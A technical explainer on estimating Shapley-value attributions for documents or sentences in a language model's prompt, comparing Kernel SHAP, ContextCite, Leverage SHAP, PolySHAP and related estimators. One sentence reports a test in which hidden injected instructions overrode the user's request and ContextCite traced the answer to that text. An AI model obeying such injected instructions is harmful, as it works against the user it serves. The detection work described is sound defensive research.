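The linear model has one coefficient x(i) for each document i, and it predicts the value of a subset S as:

u(S) = v(none) + sum of x(i) over all documents i in S

The coefficients must sum to v(all) − v(none), so that the model is correct for the full set as well as the empty one. Among all coefficients that meet this constraint, Kernel SHAP looks for those that minimize the weighted squared error over the other subsets:

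sum over S of w(s) × [ v(S) − u(S) ]², where w(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

Here s is the size of S, and C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. If the sum covers every subset, each x(i) equals the Shapley value φ(i).

Abraham Charnes and three co-authors proved this in 1988, according to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee reached the same result starting from LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a linear model to the effects of removing parts of the input. LIME's designers had chosen its weights by judgment, and Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights produce Shapley values. While preparing their paper, they found that an equivalent result already existed in econometrics. A weighting function of this kind is called a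 kernel, and SHAP stands for "SHapley Additive exPlanations".

The formula for w(s) divides by zero for the empty and full sets. Lundberg and Lee treat the resulting infinite weights as constraints, because any error on those two sets would make the loss infinite. In their proof, they give the two sets a large finite weight and let it grow, but they only assume that the best coefficients converge to those of the constrained problem. Van Batenburg avoids this assumption by imposing the constraints from the start.

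### The example as a regression

In the three-document example, w(s) is 1/3 for subsets of one or two documents, so all six subsets count equally. The regression is easiest to solve by pairing each subset with its complement, the documents it leaves out.

The first pair, {A} and {B, C}, has values 6 and 9. The linear model predicts x(A) for {A} and, because the coefficients sum to 10, 10 − x(A) for {B, C}. The squared errors are (6 − x(A))² and (x(A) − 1)², and their sum is smallest at x(A) = 3.5, halfway between 6 and 1. A adds 6 to an empty prompt and 1 to a prompt that already contains B and C. The pair determines the sum of x(B) and x(C), 6.5, but not the individual coefficients.

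By the same calculation, {B} and {A, C} give B a score of 3.5, while {C} and {A, B} give C a score of 2.5, the average of 2 and 3. The three scores sum to 9.5, which is 0.5 short of the total the constraint requires. Adding an equal share of the 0.5 to each score, about 0.167, increases the squared error least. The results are 3.67, 3.67 and 2.67, the exact Shapley values.

The fitted model still predicts v badly. It predicts 3.67 points for A alone instead of 6, and 6.33 for A and C together instead of 9.

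### Why the coefficients are Shapley values

The coefficients and the Shapley values have the same total, so to prove them equal we only need to show that the difference between any two documents i and j is the same in both.

At the minimum, moving a tiny amount from x(j) to x(i) can't reduce the error. The move changes u only for subsets that contain exactly one of the two documents. The weighted errors must therefore have the same total over subsets with i but not j as over subsets with j but not i. Now match each subset T ∪ {i} with T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither document. The two have the same size and the same weight, and their predictions differ by x(i) − x(j). It follows that:

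x(i) − x(j) = weighted average, over all T, of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})

There are C(n − 2, t) sets T of size t. Multiplying this number by the weight w(t + 1) gives 1/n for every t, so all sizes of T count equally in the average.

The Shapley values have the same difference. In the subset formula, v(T ∪ {i}) raises φ(i), because i can join T, and lowers φ(j), because j can join T ∪ {i}. In φ(i) − φ(j), the two weights add up to 1/[(n − 1) · C(n − 2, t)], so every size of T again gets the same total weight. The terms in v(T) and v(T ∪ {i, j}) cancel. For A and C in the example, T is either empty or {B}, and the differences are 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 9 = −2. Their average is 1, which equals 3.67 − 2.67.

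This argument holds however strongly the documents interact, but the fit must include every subset, because otherwise the linear model's errors don't balance.

### What happens when subsets are missing

If a program fits the model only to the three single documents, the fit starts from their values of 6, 6 and 2. These sum to 14, so the constraint lowers each by 1.33, giving scores of 4.67, 4.67 and 0.67. If the program uses only the three two-document subsets, the fit starts from the leave-one-out scores of 1, 1 and 3. The constraint raises each by 1.67, giving 2.67, 2.67 and 4.67, so C ranks first. The exact scores are the average of the two fits.

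With a very small budget, Kernel SHAP can therefore return little more than leave-one-out scores, or each document's value on its own, shifted to have the right sum. Both fits would be exact if v were additive over documents. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* notes that the fit is then exact for any sample that determines the coefficients uniquely. Such a sample needs at least n − 1 subsets besides the empty and full sets, or n + 1 evaluations in total, the same number as leave-one-out.

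### Choosing subsets for ten documents

The subsets of size s have a combined weight of (n − 1) / [s(n − s)]. For ten documents, this is 1 for size one and 0.36 for size five, and the total over all sizes is 5.09.

| Documents in the subset | Number of subsets | Share of total weight | Share per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 39.3% | 1.96% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 22.1% | 0.25% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 16.8% | 0.07% |
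| 4 or 6 | 420 | 14.7% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 252 | 7.1% | 0.03% |

These shares apply to squared errors in v, so they differ from the Shapley formula's weights on marginal contributions, which are equal in total for each subset size. Evaluating the 20 subsets of one or nine documents covers 39% of the weight, while evaluating all 252 subsets of five documents covers only 7%.

Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, describe the standard procedure:

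1. Evaluate v(none) and v(all).
2. Draw a size s between 1 and n − 1 with probability proportional to 1/[s(n − s)], then draw a random subset of that size. Repeat until the number of distinct subsets reaches the budget.
3. Evaluate v once for each distinct subset.
4. Find the coefficients that minimize the squared error under the constraint, counting each subset as many times as it came up.

The draws already favor subsets with large weights, so the program doesn't multiply the errors by w(s) again.

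Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give a formula for the last step. Let M be a table with n rows and n columns whose entry M(i, j) is the share of draws that contain both i and j. Let b(i) be the average of v(S) − v(none) over all draws, with draws that lack i counted as zero. In matrix notation, with **1** for a column of n ones, the scores are:

x = M⁻¹(b − c**1**), with the number c chosen so that the scores sum to v(all) − v(none)

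With one draw of each of the six subsets in the example, every diagonal entry of M is 1/2, every other entry is 1/6, and the entries of b are 3.67, 3.67 and 3.33. Without the constraint (c = 0), the scores would be 4.6, 4.6 and 3.6, which sum to 12.8. The correction subtracts 0.93 from each score, which gives the exact values. This calculation takes negligible time compared with running a language model.

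Weighting each subset by how often it is drawn adds noise. With ten documents and a budget of 100 evaluations, two evaluations go to v(none) and v(all), and a program needs about 140 draws to collect the other 98 distinct subsets. Each subset containing a single document is drawn 2.75 times on average, but one might be drawn once and another five times, although the theorem gives both the same weight. Olsen and Jullum replace the counts with fixed weights. In their tests on tabular data, their best version needed 5% to 50% fewer evaluations than the common Python package to reach the same accuracy.

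Another remedy is to evaluate some subsets exhaustively and sample only from the rest. The R package *kernelshap* evaluates every subset of size 1 and n − 1. For 4 to 16 players it also evaluates every subset of size 2 and n − 2 by default, which for ten documents means 110 evaluations and 61% of the total kernel weight. Its documentation describes pure sampling as "strictly worse" than this hybrid. With pure sampling and 140 draws, each single-document subset has about a 6% chance of never being drawn. For up to eight players, the package evaluates every subset by default.

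### How one evaluation informs every score

When permutation sampling evaluates {A, C} in the order A, C, B, it uses the result to compute the marginal contributions of C, which was just added, and B, which is added next. The result doesn't affect A's score. Each evaluation in an order affects the scores of at most two documents.

In the regression, v(AC) = 9 is evidence that A and C together are worth about 9 points and, because the scores must sum to 10, that B is worth about 1. The values of other subsets help determine how to divide the 9 points between A and C. Each evaluation therefore helps estimate every document's score, which Olsen and Jullum give as the main reason for preferring Kernel SHAP to permutation sampling when each evaluation takes a lot of computation.

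Reusing every evaluation for every document doesn't by itself guarantee a small error. A plain weighted average of sampled values, as used for semivalues, does this too, but its variance depends on the size of v(S). Kernel SHAP's variance depends on v(S) − u(S), the part of v that the linear model can't fit. If a judge scores every answer between 70 and 80 out of 100, the weighted average relies on large positive and negative terms canceling. The linear model accounts for the common 70 points through v(none), and usually for much of the remaining variation too.

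### Pairing each subset with its complement

Covert and Lee improved the method by also evaluating the complement of every subset they drew. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that this works because a document's Shapley value depends only on the difference between v(S) and v of the complement of S, for each subset S. The two values have coefficients of the same size and opposite signs. In the example, adding 5 points to both v(A) and v(BC) would leave every score unchanged.

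The linear model can't represent such a shared change, because its predictions for a subset and its complement always sum to v(none) + v(all). In the example, that sum is 10, but v(A) + v(BC) is 15. The extra 5 distorts the scores when subsets are sampled without their complements, as it did in the fits to single documents and to two-document subsets, but it cancels when they are sampled in pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired sampling separates the part of v that affects Shapley values from the part that doesn't.

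Overlap between two documents therefore causes no error once the paired samples determine the scores. *Shapley Values* proves that paired Kernel SHAP is then exact for any v without interactions among three or more documents. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that, with paired samples, adding a term for every two documents to the linear model does not change the estimated Shapley values.

For example, if a program evaluates every subset of size 1 and n − 1, the fitted score is halfway between a document's value alone and its leave-one-out score, plus a constant that is the same for every document. This takes 22 evaluations for ten documents. In the three-document example, the constant was 0.167 and came from an effect involving all three documents. The single values and pairwise interactions add up to 11 for the full set, but the actual value is 10.

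Effects among three or more documents can produce misleading scores at this budget. Suppose three of ten documents are exact copies of the only useful page, which is worth 10 points, and the other seven are irrelevant. Each copy is worth 10 alone and has a leave-one-out score of 0, so its midpoint is 5. The midpoints sum to 15, so the constraint subtracts 0.5 from each of the ten documents to bring the total down to 10. Each copy gets 4.5 instead of 3.33, and each irrelevant document gets −0.5 instead of 0. The ranking is right, but an engineer might conclude that the irrelevant documents were harming the answer. Permutation sampling would give them exactly zero after one order.

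When documents form two groups that don't interact, permutation sampling guarantees the correct total for each group. Paired Kernel SHAP also lacks this guarantee, which is partly why *Shapley Values* recommends the permutation version. That is a good reason when the group totals matter, for instance if each group belongs to one publisher, but it doesn't establish which method has the smaller error for individual documents.

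In Covert and Lee's tests on four tabular datasets, ordinary Kernel SHAP needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same error, with an average of about nine times. Their algorithm counts a pair as one sample. If the comparison does too, these ratios are half as large when measured in evaluations.

As with reversed orders, pairing a subset with its complement wastes evaluations when any two of three documents are enough to answer a question. The two values then always sum to v(none) + v(all), so the second provides no new information.

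### Bias and variance

Kernel SHAP is consistent: its scores converge to the exact Shapley values as the number of draws grows. Covert and Lee could not determine whether it is also unbiased, because the formula uses the inverse of the random table M. *Shapley Values* concludes that, strictly speaking, it isn't, because there is some chance that the draws don't determine a unique solution, however many the program makes. For example, if the only draws are {A} and {B, C}, B and C could split their 6.5 points in any way.

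That is very unlikely with ten documents and 98 distinct subsets. The bias that matters in practice is the average error when a solution exists, and it appears to be tiny. Covert and Lee estimated it for 100 predictions on each of three datasets, with 256 samples per estimate, and it rounded to zero at four decimal places every time.

They also designed a version that is provably unbiased. The expected entries of M can be calculated from the sampling probabilities without running the model. With ten documents, each document appears in half of the draws on average, and any given pair appears together in 32%. The unbiased version uses these expected shares instead of the observed ones, so only b depends on the sample. But its variance was roughly 20 and 30 times that of the original on two datasets, and more than 1,000 times on the third.

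The observed shares help because their errors tend to cancel errors in b. If document A is in more draws than expected, b(A) tends to be too high, but so are A's entries in M, and solving the equations largely removes the excess, which the unbiased version leaves in. When v is additive over documents, the original is exact after a few evaluations, but the unbiased version still has sampling error. Covert and Lee recommend the original.

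*Shapley Values* proves that, as the number of draws m grows, the error of the original version approaches a normal distribution whose standard deviation falls as 1/√m, the same rate as in permutation sampling. The paper also gives a formula for the standard deviation. In a test with four players, the formula's values closely matched the spread of 1,000 repeated estimates, even at 256 draws, the smallest number tested. This is weak evidence about 100 draws from the 1,022 subsets of ten documents, because four players have only 14 subsets besides the empty and full sets, and 256 draws sample them many times.

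The rate also assumes that the program samples subsets with replacement and weights each one by the number of times it was drawn. A program that evaluates each subset only once and then applies the theorem's weights reaches zero error after evaluating all 1,022, plus v(none) and v(all).

If v is noisy, Covert and Lee's results suggest grading each sampled subset once and sampling more subsets, rather than grading the same subsets repeatedly. They tested this on problems where v is an average over many data points. Using one random data point per sampled subset was much faster than computing the whole average each time, and the estimates still converge to the Shapley values of the average. The fit treats v(none) and v(all) as exact, so for a language model's answers it makes sense to average several gradings for each of those two values.

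### Estimating the error and deciding when to stop

Covert and Lee also estimate the uncertainty of the scores without the exact values. Their program divides the draws into batches, computes a set of scores from each batch, and measures how much the scores vary between batches. If each batch has k draws and the whole sample has m, the variance of the final scores is approximately k/m times the variance between batches.

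They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The *kernelshap* package uses 0.5% by default. Because the standard error falls as 1/√m, the program can also predict how many draws it will need. If the largest standard error is 10% of the gap after 50 draws, reaching 1% would take 100 times as many, or 5,000. With ten documents, evaluating all 1,024 subsets would take less computation and leave no sampling error.

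The error estimate is unreliable at small budgets. Dividing 100 draws into four batches leaves 25 draws per batch to estimate ten scores, and some of those draws may be repeats. The variance between such small batches may also be higher than the 1/m rule implies, which would overstate the error in the final scores.

### The L1 setting in the SHAP package

The Python package SHAP was written for models that take a row of numbers, but it also works for documents. The user supplies a function that receives a row of ones and zeros, puts the documents marked with a one into the prompt, and returns v. The background data, which the package uses to fill in missing inputs, should be a single row of zeros.

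The package's default budget is 2,048 evaluations plus two for each document. With ten documents, this is more than the 1,024 possible subsets, so the package can compute exact scores. With 20 documents, it is 2,088 evaluations, or about $10 at half a cent each, and many users will set a lower limit. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* allows ten evaluations per document for its version of Kernel SHAP, which averages repeated fits to parts of one sample. With five documents, that is enough to evaluate all 32 subsets, but the scores can still differ from the exact values because each fit leaves some subsets out.

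The package can also set some scores to zero before it fits the rest. It first runs a regression with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to the squared error and pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. The package then drops the documents with zero coefficients and fits the others without the penalty, because the penalty would shrink their scores too. The constraint on the sum still applies, so the remaining documents receive the credit that the dropped ones should have had.

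Until version 0.47.0, the default setting did this whenever the program had evaluated less than 20% of the possible subsets. It used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances the accuracy of the fit against the number of coefficients, to choose how many documents to keep. For ten documents, the threshold was about 204 evaluations. A user who ran 100 evaluations could therefore get exact zeros for documents with small but real contributions, and those zeros could disappear if the user ran enough evaluations to pass the threshold.

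Since that version, the default has been to keep ten inputs. This doesn't affect the scores with ten or fewer documents, but with more than ten it can distort them badly. Suppose 15 of 20 documents each add one point to any subset and the other five add nothing. The package would keep ten of the 15 useful documents and score them about 1.5 each, while the remaining five useful documents would get zero. More evaluations wouldn't correct this, because the limit would still be ten. Setting the `l1_reg` option to `num_features(20)` keeps all 20 documents in the fit.

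## ContextCite and newer regression estimators

An L1 penalty can distort Kernel SHAP's scores when many documents matter, but it is useful when a prompt contains far more pieces of text than the number of times a user can run the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built ContextCite for that situation, and they usually score sentences instead of whole documents. In one of their examples, about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite scores 98 sentences using 32 runs.

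### How ContextCite works

The model first answers the question with the full prompt. The program then follows four steps:

1. Keep each sentence with probability one half, independently of the others, so that every subset is equally likely.
2. Compute the probability p of the original answer from the sentences that remain.
3. Replace p with its logit, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Repeat for the chosen number of subsets, fit a linear model to the logits with an L1 penalty (a method called LASSO), and use each sentence's coefficient as its score.

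The same procedure can score a single statement in a longer answer. Then p is the probability of that statement given the answer text before it.

The logit is equally sensitive to changes in probability near 0 and near 1. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3 to the log-probability, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.1. Both rises add 2.4 to the logit. A long answer has a tiny probability, so its logit is almost the same as its log-probability and the choice between them makes little difference.

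ContextCite looks much like Kernel SHAP, but it gives every subset the same weight and doesn't require the scores to sum to v(all) − v(none). Unlike the SHAP package, it also keeps the shrunken coefficients from the penalized fit.

### Banzhaf values

Without the penalty, ContextCite's fit estimates Banzhaf values. A document's Banzhaf value is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other documents, with every subset counted equally.

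In the three-document example, the four subsets with A are worth 6, 7, 9 and 10, and the four without it are worth 0, 6, 2 and 9. Each document is in half the subsets regardless of which others are present, so the best coefficient for A is the difference between the two averages, 8 − 4.25 = 3.75. Each subset with A matches one that lacks only A, so 3.75 is also the average of A's four marginal contributions, 6, 1, 7 and 1. B's coefficient is also 3.75, and C's is 2.75. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* credits the general result to a 1992 paper by Hammer and Holzman.

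These values are close to the Shapley values of 3.67, 3.67 and 2.67, and they rank the documents in the same order. The two measures always agree when documents interact only in pairs, because in both, any other document is already present half the time. They differ here because of the one-point loss that involves all three documents. The Shapley value subtracts a third of that point from each document and the Banzhaf value subtracts a quarter, so the Banzhaf values sum to 10.25 instead of 10.

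The Banzhaf and Shapley weights differ more as the number of documents grows. With ten documents, the Banzhaf value puts 82% of its weight on subsets of three to six other documents, compared with 40% for the Shapley value. It puts only 0.2% on a document's contribution to a prompt with no other documents, compared with 10% for the Shapley value.

Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank documents differently. Suppose a page appears in three exact copies, any one of which adds 10 points while further copies add nothing, and another document adds 3 points to any subset. The Shapley values are 3.33 for each copy and 3 for the other document. A copy adds something only when both of the others are absent, which happens in a quarter of the subsets, so its Banzhaf value is 2.5 and the other document, still at 3, ranks first. ContextCite can often rank documents much as Shapley values do, but more runs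 would bring its scores closer to Banzhaf values (of the logit, and shrunk by the penalty), not Shapley values.

### When a sparse fit helps

An ordinary linear fit can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 subsets, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. The L1 penalty favors a set in which most are zero, which works if only a few sentences matter.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether statements depend on only a few sentences, using news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. They counted a sentence as relevant to a statement if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Usually only a handful qualified, even in long articles. With few runs, the LASSO model also predicted the effect of new random removals more accurately than an ordinary fit. The count probably overstates how sparse the prompts were, though,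 because when two sentences state the same fact, removing only one can have little effect.

Sparsity is a good assumption when one source determines the answer. Another test used prompts with hidden instructions meant to override the user's request. When such an attack succeeded, ContextCite gave the hidden text the highest score more than 95% of the time, although some test sets had only about 20 cases.

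The penalty can distort scores when documents repeat each other. If the program evaluated every subset, two exact duplicates, A and B, would get equal scores. In a small sample, most of the subsets containing B may also contain A. Once A is in the linear model, adding B improves the fit only slightly, and the penalty can set B's score to exactly zero.

More copies of a fact make things worse, partly because ContextCite samples subsets uniformly. Suppose five sentences in a long prompt all state the one fact that the answer needs. A random subset has a 1 in 32 chance of omitting all five, so with 32 random subsets there is a 36% chance that every subset includes at least one of them. The answer's probability would then hardly change between subsets, and ContextCite would have almost no evidence that any of the five mattered. Kernel SHAP always evaluates the empty prompt, so it would at least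 measure the total effect to be divided among the sentences.

With ten documents and 100 evaluations, an ordinary fit has plenty of data and the penalty helps much less. For long prompts, even 32 runs per answer may be too many. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a successor called AT2, which learns from earlier removals how to combine a model's attention weights. It then needs access to those weights, but no removals, for a new answer.

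### Sampling subsets by their leverage

Other researchers have kept the Shapley value as the target and tried to reduce Kernel SHAP's error at the same budget. The error formula from Liu and colleagues suggests doing this by sampling the subsets with different probabilities or by predicting v more accurately than a linear model can.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed the sampling probabilities to depend on leverage. In regression, a data point's leverage measures how strongly it can pull the fitted model toward itself. For Kernel SHAP's regression, the leverage of a subset of size s is its weight multiplied by s(n − s), up to a constant. This cancels the s(n − s) in the weight's denominator and leaves 1/C(n, s). Since there are C(n, s) subsets of size s, the total leverage is the same for every size.

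Leverage SHAP picks a subset size s from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, where n is the number of documents, then draws a random subset of that size and its complement. It multiplies each squared error by 1/[s(n − s)] to restore the weights that Kernel SHAP's theorem requires. For ten documents, 22% of the draws have one or nine documents, compared with 39% in Kernel SHAP.

Musco and Witter prove that on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) evaluations are enough for the following guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the fitted model's weighted squared error over all subsets is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible error. For the scores themselves, this implies:

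sum of squared errors ≤ ε × γ × sum of squared Shapley values

Here γ is the part of v that the best linear model misses, divided by the part that differences between the documents' scores explain. In the three-document example γ is about 19, since the overlap between A and B makes the linear model miss by several points while the scores differ by only one. Even with ε = 0.1, the bound would allow a squared error almost twice as large as the sum of the squared scores. (Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP too.)

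Musco and Witter compared Leverage SHAP with Kernel SHAP on eight datasets from the SHAP package, using ten model evaluations per input variable. On Adult, a set of census records, the typical error was about 6% of the overall size of the scores for Leverage SHAP, 10% for the SHAP package's optimized Kernel SHAP and 24% for plain Kernel SHAP. Averaged over the datasets, Leverage SHAP's squared error was about half that of the optimized version. All the models were collections of decision trees, chosen because a fast algorithm can compute their exact Shapley values.

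Leverage SHAP may improve only slightly on Kernel SHAP for ten documents. With a budget of 100, Leverage SHAP evaluates all 20 subsets of one or nine documents and about 11 of every other size. Kernel SHAP's standard procedure ends up with about 19 subsets of one or nine documents, 26 of two or eight, and 10 of five. The two samples are nearly the same, so most of any improvement would have to come from pairing and more consistent weights.

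### Correcting a surrogate's errors

Additivity allows an estimator to use almost any model of v. If f is a surrogate model, then:

φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f)

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* uses this by fitting f to some of the evaluated subsets, calculating f's exact Shapley values, and estimating those of the remainder v − f by sampling. The sampling error therefore depends only on the remainder. Suppose f adds 5 points for A, 5 for B and 2 for C in any subset that includes them. The remainder's Shapley values are then −1.33, −1.33 and 0.67, and adding them to f's values gives the exact scores.

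The surrogate must have Shapley values that a program can calculate quickly. Linear models and collections of decision trees both do, and trees can also represent rules such as "B adds little once A is present". But trees can fit the subsets they were trained on too closely, which makes the remainder smaller on those subsets than elsewhere and the correction too small. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the evaluations into parts and correcting each surrogate only on the part it wasn't fitted to, which makes the estimates unbiased. The number of evaluations that guarantees a given accuracy then grows in proportion to n, but the error also depends on how badly the worst surrogate fits.

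In tests on eight datasets, the tree version's squared error was up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few evaluations, it did worse than Kernel SHAP because the trees had too little data to learn from. If the surrogate is linear and the program skips cross-fitting, the correction is always zero and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP. The same approach works for Banzhaf values and Beta Shapley, where its advantage over earlier estimators was often larger.

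### Adding interactions to the regression

*PolySHAP* keeps the regression but adds terms for groups of documents. A group's term counts only when all its documents are in the prompt. After the fit, each document's estimated Shapley value is its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every group it belongs to.

In the three-document example, a model with every possible term fits v exactly. Its coefficients are 6, 6 and 2 for the single documents, −5 for A and B together, 1 for A and C, 1 for B and C, and −1 for all three. A's score is 6 − 5/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 3.67. A model with fewer terms also gives exact scores if it is fitted to every subset. With only a sample of subsets, the extra terms help by accounting for variation that would otherwise appear as error.

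The number of terms grows quickly. For ten documents, a model with a term for each document, each of the 45 pairs and each of the 120 groups of three has 175 coefficients and needs more than 175 evaluations. Since the pair terms don't change the Shapley estimates under paired sampling, a user with a budget of 100 evaluations could gain only by including some of the groups of three.

Fumagalli and colleagues found a way to leave out many of the terms. They split v into an odd part, which changes sign when a subset is replaced by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

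- odd part of v(S) = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2
- even part of v(S) = [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2

A alone is worth 6 and its complement, B and C, is worth 9, so the odd part is −1.5 and the even part is 7.5. Only the odd part affects Shapley values. In the example, the even part accounts for 99% of the linear model's squared error, which is why the bound for Leverage SHAP is so loose there.

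PolySHAP's terms mix the odd and even parts. Fumagalli and colleagues instead use Fourier terms, which equal 1 when a subset contains an even number of a group's documents and −1 when it contains an odd number. Replacing a subset with its complement always changes the sign of the term for a group of three, so that term belongs entirely to the odd part, while the term for a pair keeps its sign. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits decision trees to the evaluated subsets to find the most important groups of odd size, then runs a regression with only those groups' terms. Like PolySHAP, it gives the exact Shapley values once the program has evaluated every subset.

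### Errors on a common benchmark

Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight problems with 14 to 101 players, using about 100 evaluations per player. The table gives the mean squared error of five of these estimators on two of the problems, in units of 0.00001, and each one's average rank over the problems it ran on. In the first problem, the players are the 14 words of an excerpt from a film review, and DistilBERT, a small language model, predicts whether the review is favorable. The second problem uses tabular real estate data with 15 input variables.

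| Estimator | Film reviews | Real estate | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 530 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 34 | 3.25 |
| PolySHAP with groups of three | 8.0 | 0.032 | 3.25 |
| Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 0.051 | 1.50 |

Leverage SHAP has about an eighth of the error of permutation sampling on the film reviews, so regression clearly helps with at least one kind of text. The more elaborate methods add less there. Terms for groups of three reduce the error a thousandfold on the real estate data but don't help on the reviews. The tabular results also favor estimators that fit trees, because the models being explained are made of trees, as *PolySHAP* points out about its own tests.

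None of these benchmarks used documents in a language model's prompt. The film reviews are the nearest case, but removing a word from a review is quite different from removing one of several passages that state the same fact. The benchmarks' budget also doesn't suit a small set of documents. One hundred evaluations per player covered 9% of the subsets of 14 words, but with ten documents it would cover 1,000 of the 1,024 subsets, so evaluating all of them would take little extra computation.

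### Repeated fits on retrieved passages

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* does test its estimator on retrieved passages, against exact Shapley values. It introduces a framework called RAG-E, in which v is the probability of each token of a fixed answer, so that every document gets a score for every token. The estimator, PMCSHAP, gets more out of each evaluation by fitting Kernel SHAP many times:

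1. Evaluate N subsets, sampled together with their complements. The rule of thumb is ten per document, or all 2^n subsets if that is fewer.
2. Pick a smaller number of these results at random, again in complementary pairs, and fit Kernel SHAP to them.
3. Repeat the second step, 200 times by default, and average the scores.

Only the first step runs the language model. The repeated fits reuse stored results, so they take little time but add no new information about v.

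The test used 200 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, with five passages per query. The passages averaged 56 words. With 20 evaluations per query and ten in each fit, PMCSHAP came closer to the exact values than ordinary Kernel SHAP did. The improvement over Kernel SHAP with the same kind of sampling was statistically significant when PMCSHAP averaged at least 40 fits. With 200 fits, the improvement was significant for budgets of 15 to 25 evaluations.

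Across ten runs of the whole procedure, Kernel SHAP with complementary pairs gave the most consistent scores, and PMCSHAP's scores varied somewhat more. A user who wants consistent scores across runs might prefer Kernel SHAP with complementary pairs, even though its scores were further from the exact ones on average.

Five passages have only 32 subsets, so budgets of 15 to 25 evaluations cover 47% to 78% of them. For ten documents, the rule of thumb of ten evaluations per document gives 100 evaluations, which cover only 10% of the subsets. The test is therefore weak evidence that the rule gives enough evaluations for larger sets.

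RAG-E's scores on other question sets, with ten passages per question, also give some support to ContextCite's sparsity assumption. A few passages had high scores, and most of the rest scored near zero.

### Choosing subsets as results come in

All the methods so far, except some that use a pilot sample, choose subsets without considering which documents seem to matter. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use earlier results to choose each new subset. The term "multi-armed bandit" comes from the problem of a gambler who must decide which slot machines to play while still learning their payouts.

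Their program models v, the average log-probability per token of the original answer, as a linear function of the sentences present. It keeps a probability distribution over the coefficients, which starts wide and narrows as results arrive. In each round it draws one random set of coefficients from this distribution, builds a prompt from the sentences whose drawn coefficients are positive, runs the model and updates the distribution. Sentences that seem useful therefore go into most prompts, and those of uncertain value go into only some. Each sentence's final score is the average of its coefficient under the distribution.

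Pan and colleagues report that their bandit method needs up to 30% fewer model runs. They removed the highest-scoring sentences from the prompt, had the model answer again, and measured the new answer's similarity to the original. Lower similarity means the method found more influential sentences. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top three sentences lowered the similarity to 0.421 for the bandit method after 40 runs and to 0.444 for SHAP after 60. On news summaries, the bandit method had no advantage, with a similarity of 0.485 compared with 0.483 for SHAP after 40 runs each.

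Pan and colleagues also compared the scores with human labels on 200 HotpotQA questions. After 40 runs, 78% of the bandit method's top-ranked sentences were ones that people had marked as supporting the answer, compared with 68% for SHAP. ContextCite did worse than the bandit method throughout the similarity tests, which they attribute to LASSO needing more data than 20 to 60 runs provide.

None of these tests compares the scores with exact Shapley values, and there is little reason to expect them to match. The program increasingly samples prompts that contain sentences it has estimated to be useful, and it doesn't reweight the results to compensate, so the scores depend on which subsets it sampled. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the program can settle on a poor solution if it stops exploring too soon, and that SHAP or ContextCite may do better when the budget is large.

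The approach suits a long prompt of mostly irrelevant sentences better than a short list of useful documents. In the three-document example, every document adds value to every subset of the others. Once the program's estimates show this with little uncertainty, it keeps choosing all three, and the full set's value of 10 doesn't show how to divide the credit.

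## Accuracy measured against exact values

With six to ten documents, researchers can run the model on every subset, calculate the exact Shapley values and measure each estimator's error. Three studies have done this with documents given to a language model, and their results differ on which estimator comes closest. The table covers only generic estimators, which do not use the content of the documents.

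| | Nematov and colleagues | Ye and Yoganarasimhan | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 48 | 295 |
| Documents per question | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Value function | Log-probability of the original answer | Grade of a new summary | Grade of a new answer |
| Unit of cost | Evaluations | Distinct subsets | Tokens |
| Main comparison with exact values | Correlation and ranking | Average size of the error | Ranking |
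| Best generic estimator | Kernel SHAP | TMC-Shapley | Kernel SHAP |

### Ten documents and up to 100 evaluations

Nematov and colleagues took 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions. Each question came with ten documents: five that could contribute to the answer, four on the same topic that could not, and one that was irrelevant. Qwen (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama (8 billion) answered the questions. A judge model accepted 64% to 72% of the answers on Natural Questions and 73% to 84% on BioASQ, so some of the document scores are for wrong answers.

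Each sampling method got 32, 64 or 100 evaluations, which is 3%, 6% or 10% of the 1,024 subsets. Leave-one-out always takes 11 evaluations. Kernel SHAP came closest to the exact values on most measures with all three models, followed closely by ContextCite. TMC-Shapley came third and improved steadily with more evaluations. Beta Shapley and leave-one-out did worst.

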